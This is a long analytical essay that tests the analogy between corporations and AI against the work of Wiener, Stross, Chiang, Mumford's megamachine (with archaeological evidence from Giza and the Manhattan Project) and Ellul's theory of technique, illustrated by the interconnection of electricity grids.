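# Mumford, Ellul, Galbraith and Winner on organizations that escape human control, and what they tell us about AI

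## Corporations described as machines, from 1950 to the AI debate

People set up large organizations to do what no individual could do alone, such as running a railway or fighting a war. Some writers have argued that these organizations can escape their founders' control and pursue ends that nobody in particular chose. Four authors made this argument in books published between 1954 and 1977: the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the American historian Lewis Mumford, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the political theorist Langdon Winner. A similar claim, the corporation-as-AI analogy, has since appeared in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that corporations already behave like artificial agents pursuing goals their human members did not choose. If the analogy is sound, the long record of attempts to control companies is also evidence about how people might control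 AI systems and what to expect of organizations in which AI agents do most of the work.

### Machines of flesh and blood

The comparison is older than any of the four books. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) described bureaus, armies, vast laboratories and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". Wiener taught at MIT and had coined the word "cybernetics" for a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. He had worked on the mathematics of aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and refused military work afterwards, so the purpose of a machine was a practical question for him.

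Wiener started by distinguishing "know-how", the skill to accomplish a purpose, from "know-what", deciding what the purpose should be. He thought Americans had plenty of know-how and very little know-what. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested only in the mechanism, not the music. People with that attitude will accept a machine's decisions without asking much about the principles behind them, and Wiener used two old stories to show where this leads.

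Wiener compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the charm in W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*. A father wishes on the charm for a sum of money, and a man from his son's employer then brings him exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Such a machine, Wiener argued, is just as literal-minded. It answers the question its user asks, so the user needs to ask the right one. He compared a machine that can learn to the angry djinnee that a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *One Thousand and One Nights*. This kind of machine decides on the basis of what it has learned, and need not decide as its owner would have.

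Wiener held that it does not matter what a machine's parts are made of. When an organization uses people "as cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings, they are elements in a machine. A benefits clerk who must apply a rule, with no authority to ask whether it makes sense for the family at the counter, is doing the work of a switch. An office full of such clerks will carry out a badly framed rule thousands of times, exactly as written.

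Wiener, though, was describing organizations in which all orders come from above and none return. Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, points out that the first edition protested against such organizations more bluntly than the 1954 revision did. The description fits less well where staff can send objections back up and somebody listens. Wiener also placed the danger in what people make of the machine. He called the djinnee a "unifying figure of speech" for a corporation, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a corporation has a will of its own.

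### Slow AIs

The science fiction writer Charles Stross went further in a December 2017 talk to the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Leipzig. He said humanity had already developed artificial intelligence, some time between 1553 and 1844, in the form of the "very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". Until 1844, each new company in Britain needed a royal charter or its own act of Parliament. That year, Parliament let people register a company for a fee.

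Stross argued that the law treats a company as a person and that a company can replace any of its staff, including the chief executive. Whatever its stated business, every company also has the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because without money it goes bankrupt or a bigger company takes it over. AI theorists make a related point, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Stross likened a company's pursuit of revenue to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose single goal is to make paperclips and which turns all the metal in the solar system into them. A company usually earns its money through its stated business, but sometimes lobbying is more profitable. His example is the car industry, which spent heavily to get laws and cities that suit cars, while road accidents came to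 kill about one and a quarter million people a year.

Regulators are meant to restrain such companies, and Stross gave two reasons why they often fail. The people who understand an industry well enough to regulate it tend to come from it, and rules arrive late. European rules on website cookies appeared in 2011, when advertisers already had other ways of tracking people. But his car example counts against his pessimism, because it shows outside control working after some decades. By his account, brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra in the 1930s, and governments have since forced manufacturers to build far safer cars.

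A bigger difficulty is that the corporation's goal changes during the talk. Stross describes it at different points as revenue, the return on shareholders' investment, expansion into new markets, and the wishes of whoever is in charge. These goals can conflict. A chief executive who pays far too much for rivals increases revenue but makes the shareholders poorer. Stross admitted that real companies have several agendas where the paperclip maximizer has one, but that difference weakens the analogy considerably. Without knowing what a company is maximizing and who chose that goal, one cannot say that it has escaped anyone's control.

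Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, made the same comparison that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), but for a different purpose. Elon Musk had been warning of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technologists find this plausible because they already know companies that behave that way. He argued that when people in Silicon Valley try to imagine superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

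Chiang argued that the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's present course is a good idea, and that corporations lack it too. He acknowledged that the people who run companies have insight, but said capitalism does not reward them for using it and teaches them to replace their own judgment of what is good with the market's. He therefore thought the check had to come from outside, through regulation, and internet companies faced almost none. He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligence emerging. Cory Doctorow, writing up Stross's talk for Boing Boing (2017), said that he, Stross and Chiang shared the view that tech billionaires project onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally command.

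The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 on his blog Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted the resemblance. Evolution optimizes for reproduction and capitalism for money, and a future superintelligence would be one more non-human optimizer. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander rejected the inference that superintelligent AI will therefore never exist. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in its mechanism, he argued, but nobody concludes from the existence of stars that there will never be fusion power plants. He also saw little merit in explaining the fear of AI as projection, because any belief can be explained that way. He added that the fear began with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer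 Eliezer Yudkowsky, not in Silicon Valley.

Alexander is right that a likeness between companies and computers is no evidence that the danger from computers is unreal. But his post doesn't argue that the danger is real, either. When a reader complained about this, he answered that he would respond once Chiang made an argument about AI itself. Chiang had already made a short one, that superintelligence is so vague an idea that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie or a recluse that proves theorems. Alexander's objection also mostly doesn't apply to Stross, who used the history of companies to guess how electronic AI would behave.

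Chiang later made an argument that depends less on this dispute and treats companies and AI as parts of a single problem. In a passage reproduced in Bruce Schneier's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he argued that it will always be possible to build AI that pursues shareholder value, meaning returns to a company's owners, above all else. He expected most companies to prefer that AI to one with principles.

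### Who controls a corporation

Chiang's later remark assumes that companies serve their shareholders. But by the late 1950s, most American experts thought that managers, not shareholders, were in charge. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means had made that case in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), using statistics Means had compiled for an article the year before.

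In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) divided what people loosely call owning a business into ownership, control and management. Ownership means having an interest in the enterprise, such as a claim on its profits. Control means having power over it, which in practice is the power to choose the board of directors. Management means running it. Henry Ford had all three at the Ford Motor Company. Ownership and control are separated in a company with a great many small shareholders, where the shareholders have the interest and somebody else has the power.

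Means's clearest example was the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder held 0.34 percent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 percent. Before each election of directors, shareholders in such a company could sign their votes over to a committee that the existing management had picked, not vote at all, or attend the meeting, where their votes would make no difference. So the managers in effect chose the directors who supervised them, and could go on doing so indefinitely. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

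A shareholder with enough stock could still defeat a company's managers. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of the voting stock of Standard Oil of Indiana, set out to remove its chairman, who had refused to resign. He needed an expensive campaign for other shareholders' votes and the influence of the Rockefeller name, and four days before the election both sides were reportedly claiming a majority. Rockefeller won with the votes of 59 percent of the stock. Means thought 14.5 percent was about the smallest holding with which anyone could keep control if the managers opposed them.

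Of the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies, he classed 44 percent as under management control, with 58 percent of the group's wealth. He conceded that many of the classifications were only careful guesses, and they overstated management control. The legal scholar Brian Cheffins writes in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* that the 1932 book counted 88 companies as management-controlled but had direct evidence for only 21 of them. A government inquiry with the legal power to demand data reported in 1940 that only 61 of the top 200 had no center of control among their owners. Berle and Means had described a trend as though it were nearly complete, but it did continue. By 1950 at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies held less than one percent of their company's voting stock. Today big institutions such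 as pension and index funds hold most shares, and some legal scholars think Berle and Means's account no longer applies. Cheffins disagrees, because most of these investors stay passive.

The separation creates what economists call the principal-agent problem: the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe what they do. Here the shareholder is the principal and the manager is the agent. A manager may prefer a bigger company or a quieter life to higher dividends, and the shareholder sees only the results, which also depend on luck. Scattered ownership makes this worse. Suppose a thorough investigation of the Pennsylvania's management would have cost its largest shareholder $10,000. That shareholder would have received 34 cents of every $100 the investigation gained for all shareholders, so it would have broken even only if the total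 gain reached about $3 million. The other shareholders, who held smaller stakes, had even less reason to investigate.

A manager who ignores good instructions poses a different problem from the monkey's paw, which obediently grants a bad wish. Comparisons between corporations and AI tend to conflate the two problems. Chiang's corporation is like the paw because it follows market incentives exactly, with terrible results, while a company whose managers no longer answer to its owners is closer to Wiener's djinnee. The two problems also need different remedies, because closer supervision cannot correct a bad instruction, and a better instruction does not help if nobody can make the agent follow it.

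### The four authors and the modern analogy

Ellul argued in *La Technique* (1954; published in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964) that the search for the most efficient method in every field has become a process that nobody directs and that takes decisions away from people. Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970) describes how rulers since the age of the pyramids have assembled enormous machines out of human beings. Galbraith argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that power in the large corporation has passed from the owners to the specialists who pool their knowledge to make its decisions, and that these specialists run it for their own purposes. Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that people adjust their ends to fit the means they have built, so technology can escape control without any machine rebelling.

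Galbraith built on Berle and Means, and Winner argues with both Ellul and Galbraith, but it is much harder to show that the four writers influenced the modern analogy between corporations and AI. Chiang's essay names none of them, and neither does Alexander's reply. Stross sets out the analogy using Stewart Kyd's eighteenth-century definition of a corporation, which he took from Wikipedia.

Other writers on AI do cite the four, mostly for related but different arguments. Evan Zimmerman (2026) cites Ellul and Mumford as modern examples of an ancient fear of inventions, in an essay that ends by siding with the inventors. Matthew Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* builds on Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" and claims that AI will corrode liberal democracy even if it works as intended. The Galbraith whom Butterick cites is James, the economist's son. Andrew Davis (2021)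 argues that general AI ties social life more closely to corporate power, and cites Mumford's work of 1934 for the point that people often choose technologies for unconscious reasons. The closest to Chiang's reading is an essay on the website Ill Will that treats the "myth" of AI as an allegory of the present, connects that myth with Ellul and uses Mumford's word "Megamachine". Stross's and Chiang's own arguments only resemble those of the four, and writers looking at the same kind of large company fifty years apart could easily have reached them independently.

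## Mumford's megamachine, from the pyramids to the Manhattan Project

Wiener's "machines of flesh and blood" were the offices and armies of his day. Lewis Mumford thought kings had assembled the first such machine about five thousand years earlier, and that it had built the pyramids. Mumford wrote about architecture, cities and technology, and as a younger man he was fairly hopeful about machines. Then his son Geddes died in the war in Italy in 1944, and the next year the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, by the historian Zachary Loeb, traces how Mumford's outlook darkened. By 1959 Mumford was calling his 1934 book on technology "something of a museum piece", because he had assumed in it that people were losing faith in the machine.

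### Two kinds of technology

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics is small-scale work that relies on skill. The craftsman or farmer stays in charge of it, even when using a machine. It never achieves anything enormous, but people practice it everywhere and it recovers easily from disaster. Authoritarian technics is large, centrally directed and immensely powerful, but unstable. It began with the first kings, around the fourth millennium BC.

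On this account, the difference between the democratic and authoritarian sides is who decides how the work is done. A farmer who drives a tractor over his own fields is on the democratic side, and a man who drags a stone under orders is on the authoritarian side. The kings' great invention was a way of organizing thousands of villagers, who until then had been too independent to work together on anything beyond the village, into specialized, replaceable parts of a single whole. Mumford later called this kind of organization a megamachine.

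### The parts of the machine

Mumford meant the word "machine" strictly. The German engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine as, roughly, a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that work under human control to transmit motion and do a job. In *The First Megamachine*, Mumford argued that the pyramid builders fit this definition because their masters had reduced them to a few mechanical tasks. As with Wiener's machines, it made no difference that the parts were bone and muscle. He thought archaeologists had overlooked the machine because it consisted only of people and existed only while they obeyed.

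A megamachine needs a ruler whose authority nobody questions. Egyptians regarded the pharaoh as a god on earth, so he could demand things that no village custom allowed and punish disobedience with mutilation or death. In the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford found the same attitude in Mesopotamia, where the command of the palace, like that of the god Anu, "cannot be altered". People obeyed the king because they believed he was divine, and a finished pyramid strengthened that belief.

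The ruler also needs experts. Egypt's priests kept the calendar and watched the stars, and the designers of the Great Pyramid used astronomical observations to line up its sides with the points of the compass. Mumford insisted that this knowledge has to stay a monopoly, because experts can't look infallible once outsiders can check their mistakes. When the Old Kingdom fell, an Egyptian named Ipuwer protested that the secrets of the temple lay bare, which Mumford took to mean that the rebels had published classified information.

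A bureaucracy of scribes, messengers, stewards and gang bosses stands between the ruler and the workers. Mumford wrote that a classic bureaucracy "originates nothing". Its officials pass orders down without changing them, whatever they may know about local conditions or feel about the people there.

At the bottom are workers so well drilled that one can replace another. By Mumford's figures there were 100,000 of them, some of them craftsmen and the rest laborers whom officials drafted from the fields every three months. Together they produced about 10,000 horsepower, or about 75 watts each, roughly what a fit person can keep up for a working day. The Great Pyramid they built is 755 feet square at the base, and its sides differ by only 7.9 inches. Mumford took this as proof that a machine had been at work, because he thought no ordinary kind of cooperation could have been so exact.

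But the precision shows only that somebody surveyed the site superbly and that masons cut stone very well, and skilled masons are hard to swap for one another. Mumford himself wrote that specialized craftsmen carried out the actual operations. His theory needs evidence of how the builders lived and received their orders, and archaeologists have found a good deal of it since he wrote.

### What archaeologists found at Giza

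The figure of 100,000 goes back to the Greek historian Herodotus, who visited Egypt some two thousand years after the pyramids were built. Hawass and Lehner (1997) write in *Builders of the Pyramids* that his guides told him 100,000 workers had labored for twenty years, but that recent estimates are closer to 20,000. Part of the gap may come from a misunderstanding. In IEEE Spectrum's (2020) account, 100,000 was the total for gangs that worked in three-month shifts, so perhaps only 25,000 men were there at any one time.

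Mark Lehner, an American Egyptologist who has spent decades at Giza, estimated the workforce in an interview for NOVA's *Excavating the Lost City*. He calculated that about 10,000 people at most quarried, dragged and set the stone, since only so many can fit around a block. Bakers, boatmen, toolmakers and scribes might bring the total to 20,000. By this estimate, the machine had a fifth of the power Mumford attributed to it, and only half of that went into the stonework.

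According to AERA's *The Lost City of the Pyramids*, Lehner's team began digging 400 meters south of the Sphinx in December 1988 and found the town where the builders lived. The center of the town has long, narrow galleries, each with sleeping platforms for 40 to 50 people. Lehner thinks these barracks held at least 1,600 workers at a time, and perhaps 4,000 if they had an upper floor.

Much of what the team found supports Mumford. Lehner thinks the work was very probably compulsory. Lehner (2019) writes in *Neighborhood to National Network* that central authorities laid out the whole twenty-hectare settlement. Officials with titles such as Overseer of the King's Work left their seals among the large houses on the west side. The officials probably weighed the workers' copper tools before and after each job to check whether anyone had shaved off some of the metal.

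However, the orders probably didn't travel down the way Mumford described. Lehner told NOVA that he increasingly pictures a "bucket brigade" in which the king asked district leaders for labor, they asked the heads of Egypt's perhaps two or three thousand villages, and each village head sent the required number of people. This is a reconstruction, not an excavated finding. If it is right, the king relied on local leaders who had standing of their own, and his officials never had to reach every worker. Mumford had argued that no bureaucracy could govern a thousand small workshops, each with its own traditions and pride, but the king didn't need one that could if he left that job to village heads.

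The town also doesn't look like a place that ran on fear alone. The animal bones show that the workers ate a lot of beef, mutton and goat, much of it probably at feasts. Lehner compares the work to an Amish barn-raising, which a young man probably can't refuse to join but may well enjoy. On one reconstruction, each gang had 1,000 men in five groups of 200, which is as regular as anything Mumford imagined. But two of the gangs at the third pyramid, built for King Menkaure, called themselves the Friends of Menkaure and the Drunkards of Menkaure. Mumford knew of similar names and still thought the men would have felt at home on an assembly line, though to an outsider they look more like rival teams.

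The closest view of a single crew comes from the oldest papyrus archive yet found in Egypt, which archaeologists discovered in 2013 at Wadi al-Jarf, on the Red Sea coast. An inspector named Merer led a team of sailors who shipped limestone from the quarries at Tura across the Nile to Giza, and he kept a daily log of their work for months. The Past's *The Red Sea Scrolls* estimates that his boat could have carried 30 blocks of 2.5 tonnes each at a time, or 750 in a season. Four such gangs, delivering 3,000 a season, could have supplied the roughly 67,000 blocks of the pyramid's outer casing in about 22 years, within King Khufu's 28-year reign.

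Daily logs and supply accounts are what one would expect from Mumford's bureaucracy. But a crew that sailed heavy cargoes on the Nile and left its papers at a Red Sea port was clearly doing several kinds of work, not repeating one motion all day.

*The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, disputes a wider assumption behind the theory, that people need central command to cooperate on a large scale. Its examples include settlements in what is now Ukraine, older than the pyramids, where thousands of people lived over several centuries. Archaeologists have found no palace there and no sign of a ruling class. They disagree about how many people lived there and whether they stayed all year, and living side by side takes less coordination than lifting a fifty-ton slab into a tomb. But the settlements still count against Mumford's claim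 that villagers were too independent to act together voluntarily.

### The Manhattan Project

Mumford thought modern states had rebuilt the megamachine, and that war had given them the opportunity. His main example was the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) gave the wartime president the old role of king and a secret enclave of scientists that of the priesthood. Below them came a hugely enlarged bureaucracy, army and industry.

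The Manhattan Project fits Mumford's idea of the megamachine well in places. Physicists had begun to keep some of their results on chain reactions secret before any government required it, and under the project's security rules, most people were later told only what they needed for their own job. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles in the right range. Nobody told them that they were separating uranium for a bomb. Few workers outside an army have fit Mumford's description of human parts so closely. According to The Nation's *Mythologizing the Bomb*, the project employed 129,000 people by 1944. That is more than even Herodotus claimed worked for the pharaoh. The project cost about $2 billion by the end of the war.

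Mumford's account fits the control room at Oak Ridge far better than it fits the top of the project or the laboratory. An official history from the US Department of Energy begins in October 1939, when the economist Alexander Sachs went to see President Roosevelt about a letter on the uses of uranium, which Albert Einstein had written with help from the physicist Leo Szilard. The experts brought the idea to the ruler, whereas in Mumford's Egypt the king gives the original commands. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, scientists worked on two different bomb designs at once and solved problems that nobody had faced before. In *The Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes an effort that created an entirely new industry in an unusually short time, which people who originate nothing could not have done.

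Mumford's account of what came next is better supported. The scientists had begun out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and grew after the war. Mumford wrote that within ten years the megamachine was beginning to dominate key areas of the American economy, and that the atomic energy program cost $35 billion in twenty years. He added that this exceeded all American military spending on the Second World War, which is badly wrong, since the war cost around $300 billion. Growth alone also doesn't show that an organization has escaped control. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, American leaders who wanted more weapons got them.

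Mumford's theory has a gap between its ancient and modern machines. The pharaoh's machine did what the pharaoh wanted, however pointless, like the obedient monkey's paw. Mumford described the modern megamachine as nearly the opposite: no visible person gives the orders, authority lies in the system itself, and the experts who invented it can't get out of it. In a passage reproduced in McLuhan's New Sciences' *Mumford on McLuhan*, he predicted that the controllers would be its "final sacrificial victims".

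Mumford gives a mostly psychological explanation for how a machine that one man controlled became one that nobody controls. The people in charge identify the system's success with their own and feel a compulsion to extend it. But he pointed out himself that the pharaohs were the same, and they were in control, so this psychology alone can't explain how control was lost.

### The megatechnic bribe

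Mumford believed that the ancient machine ran largely on force. His explanation for why people in rich democracies go along with the modern one is the most original part of his theory. In 1964 he called the arrangement a "magnificent bribe", and later the megatechnic bribe. The system offers everyone food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that once only a few enjoyed. In return, people must accept everything the system provides and ask for nothing else. Mumford granted that these are real goods. But he worried that by keeping one democratic promise, that everyone should have a share, the system gains a hold over people that could destroy the rest of democracy. The feasts at Giza suggest that this kind of bribe is much older than he thought.

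Mumford expected computers to make the bargain worse, because they would let the center watch everybody. In passages Loeb quotes from the 1970 volume, a "Central Computer" replaces the divine king and becomes the eye of a new Sun God. Eventually no action or conversation would escape it. This was a remarkable forecast of mass surveillance, written when few people had ever touched a computer. But Mumford wrongly thought that computers could only follow programs and never invent new ones. They now write programs routinely.

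The forecast also predicted a single center, but several companies emerged instead, and they compete with one another for data. Loeb answers that Google, Facebook and Amazon are only parts of a broader system, the megamachine. This saves the theory but makes it hard to name anything in modern life that would lie outside the megamachine.

Loeb adds that the bribe has turned into blackmail. A bribe attracts people to something new. Once nearly everyone has joined a platform such as Facebook, a newcomer gains little by joining, but members who have come to dislike it stay because of what they could lose by leaving, such as contact with friends. Loeb cites the media scholar José van Dijck, who wrote of the pressure to stay on social media that "the norm is stronger than the law".

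Loeb's version can be tested. People who stay on a platform because they like it should want it to go on existing, while people who stay because they are afraid of missing out should prefer everyone to leave together. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) tested this on American college students. On average, students wanted to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram while others stayed, but would have paid to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up at once. This result fits the blackmail explanation, at least for these two apps and this age group.

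### Walking out

Mumford believed that because the machine is made of people, they can stop it by refusing to be its parts. Once people no longer obeyed the king, he wrote, the machine "went dead". He ends the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine* by promising that the gates of the "technocratic prison" will open as soon as we choose to walk out.

Egyptian history gives this mixed support. Mumford wrote that a shattering revolt came soon after the Great Pyramids, but the Old Kingdom lasted for nearly four centuries after Khufu came to the throne. Egyptians stopped building giant pyramids much earlier, after about three generations, but Lehner's explanation to NOVA involves no revolt. People who had worked at Giza went home, the provinces developed, and local leaders started building large tombs of their own. Much later, in the twelfth century BC, the craftsmen who made the royal tombs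 near modern Luxor did stop work, in the earliest known strike. They stopped because their grain was late and went back when officials paid them, so they wanted their wages, not an end to the megamachine.

People refused to go on with the Manhattan Project, too. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. In July 1945 Szilard, who had helped start the project, circulated a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first been offered public surrender terms and rejected them. About seventy scientists signed, but neither the petition nor Rotblat's departure changed what happened.

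These failures show a tension between Mumford's claim that the machine's workers are interchangeable and his claim that they can resist it by refusing to take part. If workers are interchangeable, one person walking out barely affects the machine. Refusal works only when many people leave together or when those who leave are hard to replace, and people who are hard to replace were never the drilled parts Mumford describes. By the summer of 1945 even the physicists had lost most of their leverage, because they had already done the work that nobody else could do.

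A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted Mumford's "taste for ponderous slogan" but found the argument elaborate and often sensible. It is hard to assess partly because Mumford mixes slogans with testable claims. Archaeologists can investigate how many people built the Great Pyramid and who gave them their orders, and Mumford was at least partly wrong about both. But no discovery could show whether the megamachine is, as he put it, "oriented toward death". The bribe in its general form is also untestable, since every comfort that people enjoy counts as evidence for it.

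The promise about the prison gates can't be proved wrong either, because if the gates stay shut, someone can always say that too few people chose to leave. But it implies a narrower claim that can be tested: we should see an organization slow down or change course when people it can't replace withhold their work. Mumford saw how that might stop being true. In the 1964 essay, he called human parts "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient servomechanisms", meaning control devices with purposes of their own, and he thought automation was already reducing the system's dependence on them.

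## Ellul's technique and the joining of electricity grids

Mumford thought people could leave the megamachine if enough of them chose to. Jacques Ellul was less hopeful. In the last chapter of *The Technological Society* (1964), he wrote that people have enclosed themselves in an artificial world with "no exit". He also described a process that nobody runs, whereas Mumford's machine had a ruler at the top, at least in Egypt.

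Ellul taught history and sociology at the University of Bordeaux and had been a leader in the French Resistance. His book reached English readers partly through the novelist Aldous Huxley, who told its eventual translator about it. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, Huxley thought Ellul's book would become one of the century's best works of social criticism.

### The one best way

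Ellul's subject is technique, by which he meant all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have worked out by reason and found to be the most efficient available at the time. Assembly lines, filing systems, vaccination schedules and advertising campaigns are all examples of technique, and machines are only the most obvious kind. Ellul thought new ways of organizing people had mattered more than the machines of the Industrial Revolution and had mostly come before them.

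People have always used methods, but Ellul argued that they used to choose them for several reasons, including efficiency, custom, religion and looks. Manufacturers put cast-iron flowers on early sewing machines, for example. He thought that in modern societies efficiency pushes out the other reasons.

Ellul's central argument starts with an organization that has a goal its staff take for granted, such as delivering parcels. Its specialists measure the available methods, for instance by the cost of each delivery, and then there is nothing left to decide. Ellul wrote that nobody has a personal choice about whether four is greater than three. The manager who signs the order is only recording which method measured best. A manager who chooses a slower method will lose business to a competitor who uses the faster one.

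Ellul called this automatism. His argument requires only that many people separately apply the same rule, though he often wrote as if technique were a creature that selects and demands things.

Technique also grows through what Ellul called self-augmentation. Thousands of mostly anonymous people make small improvements, and each new method can combine with those that already exist. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Ellul concluded that technical progress within a civilization is irreversible and speeds up.

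One technique also tends to create a need for another. The flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn, so inventors built spinning machines. These produced more yarn than the weavers could use, which led to the power loom. Ellul expected similar pressures to spread technique to every society, mainly through trade and war. A society that loses a war to a better-organized army has a strong reason to copy that army's organization.

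The last and most disputed property is technique's autonomy from morals and politics. Ellul thought that democracies' scruples slow them down, because they must debate and justify each step, but that they eventually give in to technique. In *Technique and Control*, the sociologist Frank Elwell (2026) judges that Ellul's theory has held up well. His example of a democracy giving in is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and which greatly extended the American government's surveillance powers. This is weak evidence for Ellul, because Congress was responding to an attack, and nobody had shown by measurement that the new powers were the most efficient way to prevent another.

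### Why separate grids join

Electricity, one of Ellul's examples, is a better test because engineers can calculate what it costs to stay separate. Suppose two towns each depend on several generators, the largest of which produces 50 megawatts. Each town needs another 50 megawatts in reserve in case that generator breaks down. If they build a line between them, they can share one reserve. If each large generator is out of action one day in a hundred, and the breakdowns are unrelated, both will be out together only one day in ten thousand. The towns save the price of a power station and accept a very small extra risk.

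Ellul argued that separate electricity networks have to join, and that a joined network needs a central planner. Somebody must decide where to build the next power station and which stations should run at any moment, and no local company can decide that for all the others. He thought the planner would eventually have to be the state. He expected the state to take the same role wherever a technique grew too expensive for private owners or caused harm that they would not deal with themselves. As Elwell summarizes him, Ellul found it unthinkable that electricity grids, nuclear energy or communication networks could be run without state ownership "or at least strong regulatory oversight".

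France had just gone through this sequence. According to *Electrical grid*, an encyclopedia article, 700 French communes had electricity in 1919 and 36,528 had it in 1938, by which time a high-voltage network joined almost the whole country. The state nationalized the industry in 1946, eight years before Ellul's book came out in French. So part of what he presented as a general necessity described recent French history. The decision to nationalize was also political. In its 1944 program, the Resistance had demanded public ownership of energy, the big banks and insurance companies as a way of taking power from the rich.

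Ellul was mostly right about interconnection itself. The Nautilus Institute's *The European Interconnected Network* reports that Europe's joined network serves more than 600 million people in over 40 countries. As in the example of the two towns, companies first linked their grids so that they could keep smaller reserves and cope better with breakdowns.

But the grids weren't joined automatically. *Ideas, Individuals and Institutions*, a history of European electricity policy from 1914 to 1957, describes a community of power producers, engineers and equipment manufacturers who shared a belief in "rationalisation through interconnection" and promoted it for decades. Ellul could fairly answer that he had just such people in mind. Still, if they had to campaign for the most efficient method, measuring its efficiency was not enough to get it adopted.

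Politics has also decided which grids countries join. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania already belonged to a large network, run from Moscow. In February 2025 they left it to be free of Russian control and connected to the grid of continental Europe, after spending about €1.6 billion on preparations, much of it from the European Union. As Ellul would have predicted, none of the three considered staying on its own for good, but efficiency doesn't explain why they changed networks.

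In North America, interconnection stopped well short of a single grid. Energypedia's *The Evolution of Interconnected Systems* lists four giant systems: the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Quebec. The generators within each system turn in step. Some engineers call the Eastern system, which has thousands of generators and no single owner, the largest machine in the world.

### Who owns the grid and who runs it

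Ellul's prediction about ownership was much less accurate. He agreed with Marx that capitalism would eventually give way because companies hold back technical progress, both by using old machines until they have paid for them and by using patents to stop others from adopting better methods. From the 1990s, governments instead opened electricity to more competition. Until then, a single company in most places had generated the electricity, carried it over long distances and delivered it to homes. Britain broke up its main state electricity company in 1990 and sold most of its power stations separately from the high-voltage lines. In 1996, American regulators ordered the owners of such lines to carry their competitors' power, and the European Union began to open its national markets.

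These reforms split up ownership, but grids still need coordination because supply has to match demand from second to second, or equipment starts to shut itself down. Each region therefore still has a system operator, which tells power stations when to produce more or less. Some operators are private companies or non-profit bodies, and others belong to the state. Britain took its operator back into public ownership in October 2024 but left most power stations and lines privately owned. France let private investors buy part of its national electricity company in 2005 and bought them out in 2023. Ellul was right that somebody has to coordinate the grid, but the state doesn't have to own the industry for that to happen.

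Europe is harder still for him to explain, because its joined network has no central planner at all. Singh, writing for the Nautilus Institute, explains that national operators remain responsible for their own networks and plan the lines across borders by mutual agreement, while the European Commission provides common policies for EU members. (Langdon Winner, who learned a great deal from Ellul, also disagreed with him about centralization.)

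Relying on agreement between operators has drawbacks. On November 4, 2006, a German operator switched off a line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. The operator had moved the switching forward by several hours, which left its neighbors too little time to check the effects. Other lines overloaded, the European network split into three parts, and about 15 million households lost power. Operators then set up regional centers to coordinate more closely. This is some evidence of the pressure toward central control that Ellul described, but the operators responded by cooperating more, and no European state or ministry took over the network.

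### Texas stays separate

Texas is the clearest exception to Ellul's claim that separate networks must join. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave the federal government authority over electricity sold across state lines. Most Texas utilities kept their lines inside the state so that the federal government could not regulate their prices.

In May 1976, Central and South West tried to end this arrangement. The company owned utilities in both Texas and Oklahoma and wanted to run them as a single system, as federal law required of such companies. One night, one of its Texas subsidiaries sent power to Oklahoma for a few hours without warning the other Texas utilities, which cut their connections to it when they found out. After years of lawsuits, the two sides settled on a few limited links to neighboring grids, of a kind that does not bring Texas under general federal regulation. In 2021, all the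 state's outside links could carry a total of about 1,200 megawatts, less than two percent of its peak winter demand.

In February 2021, exceptional cold froze power stations, gas wells and pipelines across the state. The system operator had to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand at one time to keep the grid from collapsing. About 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from the cold and some from other causes, such as road accidents. Another estimate, based on how many more people than usual died that week, was around 700.

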